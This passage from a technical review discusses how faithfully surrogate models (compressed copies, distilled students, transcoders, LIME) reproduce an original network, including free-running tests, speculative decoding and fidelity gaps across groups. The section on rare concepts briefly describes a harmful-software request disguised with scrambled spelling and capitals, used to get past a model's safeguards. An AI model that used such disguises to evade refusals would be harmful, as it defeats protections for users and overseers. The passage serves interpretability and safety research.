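Ramesh and colleagues compared this method with two others, one that trains the student to reproduce the teacher's complete outputs and one that minimises the KL from student to teacher. The three methods' average scores did not differ significantly on the maths tasks or on the commonsense tasks. On instruction following, where answers are open-ended, students trained partly on their own text improved significantly, while those trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs did not. This fits the theory of exposure bias, but students trained on student-to-teacher KL also improved, so the benefit may come from learning the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. The comparison also measured performance rather than fidelity.

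### Scores for a complete output

Evaluating free generation requires scores that apply to whole outputs. In *Divergent Token Metrics*, Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023) proposed two for compressed models. The first divergent token is the number of tokens before the compressed model first picks a different token from the original. The share of divergent tokens is a count, despite its name, of all such differences in the text. Both take a single pass of the compressed model over text the original generated by greedy decoding.

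They proposed these scores because perplexity on ordinary text can miss such changes. They prove that two models can have almost the same perplexity on a text even when they differ in every greedy decision. Deleting random weights should do more damage than deleting the smallest ones. In their pruning experiments on Llama 2, the position of the first divergent token could distinguish the two, while perplexity did no better than guessing.

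Measuring the compressed model's loss on the *original's* greedy text is more informative. Wherever the compressed model ranks another token above the original's, it gives the original's token a probability of at most one half, so the loss there is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. An average loss of 0.05 nats therefore means that the two models' top tokens differ at no more than about 7% of positions. A high loss doesn't show that they differ often, because an exact copy of an uncertain model also has a high loss.

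Each of the usual scores leaves something out:

| Score | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Position of the first divergent token | Whether the difference matters, and everything after it |
| Exact match | How close the outputs are when they don't match |
| Same final answer | Whether the models reached it in the same way |
| Word overlap | Different wording with the same meaning, and similar wording with the opposite meaning |
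| Embedding similarity | Small changes of wording that reverse the meaning |

Suppose the original network writes "The mushroom is safe to eat". One surrogate writes "Eating it poses no risk", which means the same but shares no words with the original. Another writes "The mushroom is not safe to eat", which contains all the original words but reverses the advice. An F1 score on shared words gives the first surrogate 0 and the second 0.92. Embedding similarity, which compares numerical summaries of the two texts, should do better on the paraphrase, but it can still rate a sentence as close to its negation because both are about the same topic.

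Ramesh and colleagues measured agreement on final answers and also compared the text of the reasoning. For the text they used BLEU, a machine translation score that counts matching word sequences. They report that students can perform well without replicating the teacher's reasoning steps, and warn that distillation may not preserve how the teacher reaches decisions. A low BLEU score is weak evidence of different reasoning, because a student that follows the same steps in other words also scores low. A better test would compare intermediate results, such as the subtotals in an arithmetic problem.

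Answers are often more stable than the text that leads to them. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, half of the outputs had diverged by about the second token, yet accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 55.3%. The published difference and its *p*-value of 0.053 imply that 26 problems went from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right. The other 111, or 74%, were right both times or wrong both times. This is still poor fidelity for a surrogate, because about one problem in four changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

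Helcig and colleagues also ran compressed copies of Qwen3-8B freely, sampling three answers to each of 1,319 maths problems. They recorded how much reasoning the models wrote before answering:

| Version | Bits per weight | Accuracy | Average reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 94.1% | 2,051 |
| Tuned to match the original's probabilities | 5.70 | 93.8% | 2,051 |
| Tuned to preserve accuracy | 4.72 | 94.7% | 2,097 |
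| Uniform 4-bit | 4.00 | 94.6% | 2,111 |

The 5.70-bit copy, which changed at least one token in all 15 answers, produces reasoning of the same average length as the original's and is almost as accurate. The other two copies write 2% to 3% more. This difference is small compared with the variation of about 19% between runs of the same model on the same problem, but it is highly significant over so many problems, and it remains when both models answer correctly every time. Accuracy scores don't reveal it, since both copies score slightly higher than the original. Length is a crude measure because two models can write equally long arguments for different answers, but it can reveal a change in behaviour that builds up over thousands of tokens.

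### Speculative decoding as a test of agreement

Speculative decoding tests agreement between two models as part of its normal operation. A small, fast draft model proposes a few tokens, and the larger target model checks them all in one pass. The target keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token, and the draft model continues from there. The more often the two models agree, the fewer passes the target needs.

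Under greedy decoding, the target keeps a token if it would have chosen the same one. Under sampling, it keeps a proposed token *v* with probability min(1, *p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)), where *p* is the target's distribution and *q* the draft's. The draft proposes *v* with probability *q*(*v*), so the overall chance of acceptance is

$$\sum_v q(v)\min\left(1,\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right)=\sum_v \min(p(v),q(v))=1-\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

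This is the expected acceptance rate, which is 82% for the train sentence. After a rejection, the target draws from the probability the draft left uncovered, so the final text follows the target's distribution exactly.

Felicio tested whether scores from teacher forcing predict acceptance under sampling, using 43 pairs of target and draft models on school maths problems. The draft was a compressed copy of the target in 23 pairs and a smaller model from the same family in the other 20. Total variation measured under teacher forcing predicted acceptance with an average error of 1.3% for the compressed copies and 1.0% for the smaller models. The formula relating total variation to acceptance is exact at each position, so the test was whether total variation measured on one set of positions carries over to the positions reached during sampling.

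Greedy acceptance was harder to predict from an average. A calculation that treats disagreements as independent overestimated acceptance for all 43 pairs, by an average of 2.2 points for the compressed copies and 2.3 for the smaller models. It overestimated because disagreements cluster. After the target model corrects a token, the draft model continues in the same difficult stretch and is likely to disagree again.

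For example, if the draft model proposes four tokens per round and the target model always adds one, a round produces at most five. Generating 100 tokens with an independent 10% chance of disagreement at each would take about 24 rounds. If the ten disagreements instead come in a row, those ten tokens take ten rounds and the other 90 take 18, for a total of 28. The share of proposed tokens that are accepted falls from 77% to 64%.

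Using the full sequence of teacher-forced agreements removed nearly all the error. This is expected because greedy speculative decoding reproduces the target's text, so the sequence already contains the outcome of every check. Felicio also ran twelve target–draft pairs in vLLM, a program for serving language models. Total variation predicted greedy acceptance with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4% under the assumption of independence. Total variation did not always identify the fastest draft, since speed also depends on how efficiently each draft runs.

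A high acceptance rate is good evidence of token-level agreement on the target's text, but it doesn't measure free-running fidelity, because the target corrects every mistake before the draft can build on it. Khan and colleagues cite BitNest, a system whose low-precision drafts had an average acceptance rate of 95.2%. If that were the rate of agreement per token and disagreements were independent, fewer than 1% of the 100-token outputs the draft wrote alone would match the target's.

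Even the guarantee about the final text is exact only in theory. *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (2026) found that, in 16-bit arithmetic, outputs can differ from the reference model's. An exact match was less likely for responses that were harder for the reference model to predict. Task performance did not systematically fall.

### Few free-running tests of interpretable surrogates

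Nearly all of these measurements concern compressed models or distilled students. Researchers rarely have an interpretable surrogate generate its own text and compare it with the original's. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski score replacement models without having them generate text, as does Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*.

An exception is *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025). It replaced one MLP layer each in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M with a sparse, more readable one, and measured how many of 512 continuations exactly matched the original's for up to 32 tokens. This is an easy test, with small models, short outputs and a single replaced layer, so a good result would not carry over to a model with a surrogate at every layer. If such a model agreed with the original on 90% of tokens and the disagreements were independent, only 35% of ten-token continuations would match.

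Mazur and colleagues ran a closer equivalent in image generation. They replaced all 32 MLPs they had trained transcoders for, at every denoising step, and generated images for 512 prompts. They used cosine similarity and squared error to compare the altered generator's final output with the original's, in the compressed form that the generator works with. Each step started from the altered generator's own previous output, so errors could build up as they do in generated text.

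## Fidelity by task, token position and input group

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the original network on 99.5% of ordinary inputs, which make up 98% of the test set, and on only 40% of the other 2%. Its overall agreement rate is

$$0.98\times0.995+0.02\times0.40=0.983$$

The overall agreement rate looks excellent, but the surrogate disagrees with the original network on most of the small group, which accounts for 71% of all disagreements. A developer who looks only at the average also has little reason to fix this, because removing every disagreement on ordinary inputs would add 0.49 points to the overall rate, while raising the small group's agreement from 40% to 60% would add only 0.40.

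An overall agreement rate *A* limits how low agreement can be within a group. If the group makes up a share *s* of the inputs, its agreement rate is at least 1 − (1 − *A*)/*s*. With an overall rate of 98.3%, a group containing 10% of the inputs must have at least 83% agreement, but a group of 2% could have as little as 15%, and a group smaller than 1.7% could have none.

The remedy is to compute the score separately for each group, as with the per-class rates for a rare answer. This works for KL divergence, total variation and reconstruction error too. Each way of dividing the inputs can reveal a different problem:

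| Divide by | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Task or language | A student copies its teacher only on the kind of text used for distillation |
| Position in the text | The surrogate loses track of earlier context |
| Token frequency | The surrogate handles common words well and rare ones badly |
| The original's confidence | Decisions change even where the original was sure |
| Group of people, or topic | An explanation holds for some people or subjects and not for others |

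### Groups of people

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured whether explanation surrogates match a model equally well for different groups of people. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on four datasets, then fitted LIME and three other kinds of surrogate. They report the gap from average (overall agreement minus the lowest group's agreement) and the gap between groups (the average difference over all pairs of groups). For LIME, in percentage points:

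| Prediction | Groups | Gap from average, logistic regression | Gap from average, neural network | Gap between groups, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5, by race | 2.0 | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | 2, by sex | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Overall fidelity was above 85% in every case. The gaps were mostly larger for neural networks, possibly because a linear surrogate suits a logistic regression better.

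The group with the lowest fidelity can be the majority. With two groups, that group's gap from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the data. For income, the other group's share is about a third (6.9/20.6), so the surrogate had lower fidelity for the majority, who in this dataset are men.

SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features, had no fidelity gaps when it used every feature, because its output then matches the model's by construction at the input being explained. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues restricted it to fewer features, as people often do to make explanations readable.

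Uneven fidelity can also mislead someone who uses the surrogate to check whether the network is fair. Suppose the network approves 60% of men and 50% of women, while the surrogate approves 60% and 58%. The approval gap is 10 points for the network but only 2 for the surrogate. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the error in the gap equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, here 8 points. These averages are signed, so opposite errors cancel, and a surrogate could wrongly approve and wrongly reject many women in equal numbers and still have the right gap.

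In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used 20,000 artificial data points to study why LIME's fidelity differs between two groups. The gap reached 27.6 points when the link between the inputs and the outcome differed strongly between the groups. It never exceeded 1.6 points when they varied only the smaller group's share of the training data, from 5% to 50%.

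That suggests collecting more data on a small group may not help much, but the second experiment was an easy case because both groups followed the same rule. The network could therefore learn about the small group from the large one. On real income data, reducing men to 5% of the training set widened the gap for logistic regression from at most 1.4 points to as much as 3.8.

Explanations of language models can also be more faithful for some input groups than others. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on four BERT-based models and GPT-2, mostly with pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words. All six could show significant gender differences in faithfulness. This is only indirect evidence about surrogate fidelity, because most of the six methods don't fit a surrogate and the tests measured how the prediction changes when the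 highlighted words are hidden.

### Uneven effects of compression

Compression can also damage some inputs much more than others. For an early study, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning and 30 without any. Deleting half the weights lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. At 90% pruning, the number of such classes rose to 637.

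At 90% pruning, the most common answer of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of the 30 unpruned networks on about 10% of the test images. The unpruned networks got only about 40% of these images right. In a study, 85 people judged that 44% of a sample of these images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images.

The counts for milder compression are less informative. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers should change almost no answers, yet it produced 2,019 changed images, nearly as many as deleting half the weights (2,193). The compressed and uncompressed networks were probably trained separately. If so, much of both counts is ordinary variation between training runs.

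Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, found a recent case in speech recognition. Their system connects Whisper, a speech model, to a language model. They removed layers from Whisper, retrained the connecting part, and measured the word error rate, roughly the number of wrong words per 100 spoken:

| Speakers | No layers removed | 2 removed | 8 removed | Growth from 0 to 8 |
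|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.6 | 21.1 | 37.6 | 1.7 times |
| Asian | 13.7 | 13.1 | 26.5 | 1.9 times |
| Native Hawaiian | 13.4 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 2.3 times |
| Native American | 21.5 | 19.0 | 33.5 | 1.6 times |
| Black | 27.2 | 28.1 | 51.0 | 1.9 times |

Removing two layers lowered the overall error rate but raised it for Black speakers, who already had the highest rate. Removing eight layers widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 points. Kolluri and colleagues describe this as pruning amplifying the disparity, but the ratio between the two groups' error rates hardly changed because both rates nearly doubled. Native Hawaiian speakers, who started with the lowest error rate, had the largest relative increase.

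The small change of 0.9 points at two layers is also uncertain. Kolluri and colleagues trained each version once, so the change could come from the retraining. On English, Danish and Dutch recordings from another collection, the gaps between accents persisted but didn't clearly widen.

Error rates also don't measure fidelity. A fidelity test would count both the 2.5-point improvement for Native American speakers and the 0.9-point change for Black speakers as departures from the original, and the improvement is the larger of the two.

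Milder compression may affect inputs more evenly. Hooker and colleagues found that 8-bit fixed-point quantization significantly affected 119 classes, far fewer than heavy pruning did. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) used 13 benchmarks and found that quantization tended to slightly increase stereotypes and unfairness in generated text. These trends were generally consistent across demographic groups, though their size varied.

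### Tasks, languages and kinds of token

Speculative decoding provides some of the best evidence on how agreement varies by task, because the acceptance rate depends directly on total variation. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (Paudel, Ginn and colleagues, 2026) compared larger and smaller models from the same family, such as Qwen 3.5 9B and 0.8B, in 13 languages. Both KL and total variation tended to be higher in languages with less text available for training, though the correlations were moderate.

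They divided the divergence by the number of characters, which doesn't fully remove the effect of tokenization. If a language needs twice as many tokens per character, its divergence per character will be twice as high even when the models disagree equally at each token. The acceptance rates don't have this problem, and they also tended to be lower in languages with less text. Similarly, *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports a 13% gap in acceptance between the best and worst languages on school maths problems.

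Distillation can improve agreement on one task without helping on others. When Paudel and colleagues trained the small model on the large one's translations, acceptance tended to improve on other translation prompts but not on story writing in the same language. A developer who tested only translation would overestimate how well the small model copies the large one.

The original network's confidence only weakly predicts whether the surrogate's tokens are accepted. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (Abdellatif, 2026) analysed about 100,000 proposed tokens from 200 prompts, with TinyLlama drafting for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Task type predicted acceptance better than how many tokens ahead the draft was. Acceptance fell only slightly as entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, increased (correlations of −0.15 to −0.20). Chat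 had both the highest entropy and the highest acceptance rate.

Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found nearly all changed decisions at the steps with the smallest margins. The studies used different models and different measures. If one token has a probability of 0.40 and 60 others have 0.01 each, the entropy is high (3.1 nats) but the first choice is far ahead. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the entropy is only 0.69 nats but a tiny change can reverse the decision. Margin is therefore the better way to group tokens when the score is an agreement rate. Changed decisions at large margins deserve the most attention, because small random errors can't cause them.

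The clearest result on token position comes from a small test under teacher forcing, in which Helcig and colleagues found that changed decisions were spread evenly through the text.

### Rare concepts and an untraceable refusal

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders have a limited number of features, and ordinary training gives little weight to rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs in one of every million tokens, and without a feature for it, the fraction of variance unexplained on those tokens rises from 0.2 to 0.7. If all tokens have similar variance, the overall fraction rises by only 0.0000005. A feature for a common comma pattern could easily reduce the average error by more than that.

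*Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that its transcoders are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know. In one example of this limitation, a user disguises a request for harmful software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refuses. In the attribution graph, features related to refusal are active where the answer begins, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error terms, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal.

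The local replacement model matches the original exactly despite this failure, which would barely change a completeness score averaged over many ordinary prompts. Calculating the share of influence from error terms separately for each token would reveal it.

The researchers point out that poor reconstruction is unsurprising because the prompt is unlike typical text. But this also makes the example worrying, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text on purpose. A surrogate may therefore be least reliable on the inputs that a safety researcher most wants to understand.

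### Planned tests on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can look for this kind of failure by deciding in advance how test inputs should differ from familiar ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained a two-layer transformer to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the second layer's attention. Using 1,000 training sequences, they found the directions in which the numbers that determine where the model attends vary most, and kept only the top few.

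With four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The familiar patterns were also much shorter, so Friedman and colleagues tested short and long new patterns separately to distinguish the effects of length and structure.

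Another simplification put all the attention on the single highest-scoring position. It matched the original on every test except sequences nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate. A researcher relying on it would therefore overestimate how well the network generalizes, whereas the first simplification would lead them to underestimate it.

The test was repeated with larger models trained to predict the next character in Java functions. This time, each surrogate had one simplified attention head (a unit that selects which earlier text to use), and its agreement with the original was measured only on characters the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen in training. It didn't noticeably fall on more deeply nested Java.

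Dividing the results by type of character showed that the problem was with words that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these words to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on an unfamiliar language. The head seems to copy earlier text, which requires attending to exactly the right place. Agreement on spaces and keywords, which the model can often predict from nearby text, fell less between languages.

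Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification keeps the features that are strong in the data used to build it and loses weaker ones that the network needs on unfamiliar inputs. Fitting the surrogate to more varied data might help in some cases. The researchers used small models and simplified one component at a time, so the gaps may differ in size in a large language model with many layers replaced.

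### Finding groups automatically

A planned test can find only the differences that someone thought to look for. BehaviorBox, a method from Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, searches for groups of words on which two language models differ:

1. Represent each word in a large text collection by 768 numbers that describe its meaning and context, and add the probability that each model gives it.
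2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these representations, with extra weight on the two probabilities.
3. For each feature, collect up to 50 words that activate it most strongly. Keep the feature if the models' probabilities for those words typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than *e*.
4. Have a language model describe what the words have in common, and have a person correct or discard bad descriptions.

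Tjuatja and Neubig applied this method to about 80 million words. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had nearly identical perplexity (9.86 and 9.80 for the 7-billion-parameter versions), yet comparing them produced the most distinguishing features. OLMo was better at predicting some separators and reference-section HTML, and Llama at quotation marks and runs of tabs. Larger models predicted archaic spellings and dialect better than smaller ones, a difference on rare text that an average over all tokens mostly hides.

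BehaviorBox could also compare an original network with its surrogate. It uses only the probability of the word that appears in the text, and two models can agree on that probability but differ on all the alternatives. Adding the KL divergence or total variation between the models' predicted distributions at each word would make it a better test of fidelity.

The size of the differences it finds needs checking on new text. The two probabilities make up 70% of the magnitude of each representation, so a feature may activate because the models differ on a word. The words collected for that feature will then show a large difference partly because of how they were selected. In one check on new text, Tjuatja and Neubig predicted whether Llama or OLMo would use each of eight strings more often across 500 texts written by each model. Six of the predictions held at the 5% significance level.

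### Small groups and many comparisons

Dividing a test set leaves fewer inputs in each group. In a random sample of 1,000, the 2% group from the first example has about 20 inputs. If the surrogate agrees with the original on eight of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 64%. Narrowing it to about five points either way takes around 370 inputs from the group, or a random sample of more than 18,000. For a group with no disagreements, the rule of three applies. Collecting extra inputs from just the small group requires far fewer inputs in total, and each group can then be weighted by its real share when calculating the overall rate.

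Some groups are too small to analyse. Kolluri and colleagues required at least 200 utterances and 30 minutes of audio for each group. Balagopalan and colleagues did not analyse combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, although a surrogate could track the original network closely for each group separately and still track it poorly for a combination.

Noise also makes the worst group look worse. If five groups of 50 inputs all have a true agreement rate of 90%, the lowest measured rate will typically be about five points below the average. Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether their gaps were significantly greater than zero over five repetitions, but neither kind of gap can be negative by definition. If they applied the test to the gaps as defined, any five non-zero values would give *p* = 0.03. The size of the largest gaps is therefore better evidence of a real difference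 than their significance. Shuffling the group labels and recalculating the gap many times would show how large a gap to expect by chance.

Testing many groups produces false alarms. With 1,000 classes and a 5% threshold, about 50 should appear significant even if compression affects all classes equally. Hooker and colleagues found 58 significant classes with 16-bit weights, which is close to the number expected by chance, and 637 at 90% pruning, which is far above it.

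The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the seven ethnic groups in the speech study, the threshold becomes 0.007. The worse result for Black speakers after removing two layers (*p* = 0.009) is slightly above it, while the improvement for Native American speakers (*p* = 0.001) remains significant. For the eight predictions in the BehaviorBox study, the threshold becomes 0.006, and three of the six originally significant results remain significant.

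If a researcher looks through the disagreements and then defines a group around them, the reported agreement rate will be too low because the group includes the disagreements that suggested it. Correcting for the number of tests is not enough to fix this. A safer approach is to look for groups in one half of the data and measure agreement on them in the other half.

### Weighting disagreements by their cost

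An ordinary agreement rate treats every disagreement as equally important. If a disagreement on input *i* has a cost *c*<sub>i</sub>, the weighted version is

$$A_c=1-\frac{\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)\ne f(x_i)]}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Here are the surrogate from the first example (A) and a more even one (B), with a cost of 50 for each input in the small group and 1 for the rest:

| Surrogate | Ordinary inputs | Small group | Equal weights | Weighted by cost |
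|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.5% | 40% | 98.3% | 69.4% |
| B | 97% | 90% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The harm from a disagreement is hard to estimate, but choosing between two surrogates may not require an exact figure. Here, B is better if a disagreement in the small group is more than about 2.5 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

How heavily to weight a disagreement depends on the surrogate's purpose and can also depend on the direction of the disagreement. For a company that runs a surrogate because it is cheaper, answering a harmful request that the original would refuse may be far worse than refusing a harmless one. For a researcher who wants to know why the original refuses, both disagreements may be equally damaging.

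Kolluri and colleagues recommend using the worst group's error rate as an explicit criterion. This avoids having to choose weights, but the decision then depends on a single group, which is often small and gives a noisy result. Unequal weights also reduce precision. If 20 of 1,000 inputs are weighted 50 times as heavily as the rest, the weighted score is only about as precise as an unweighted score from 77 inputs.
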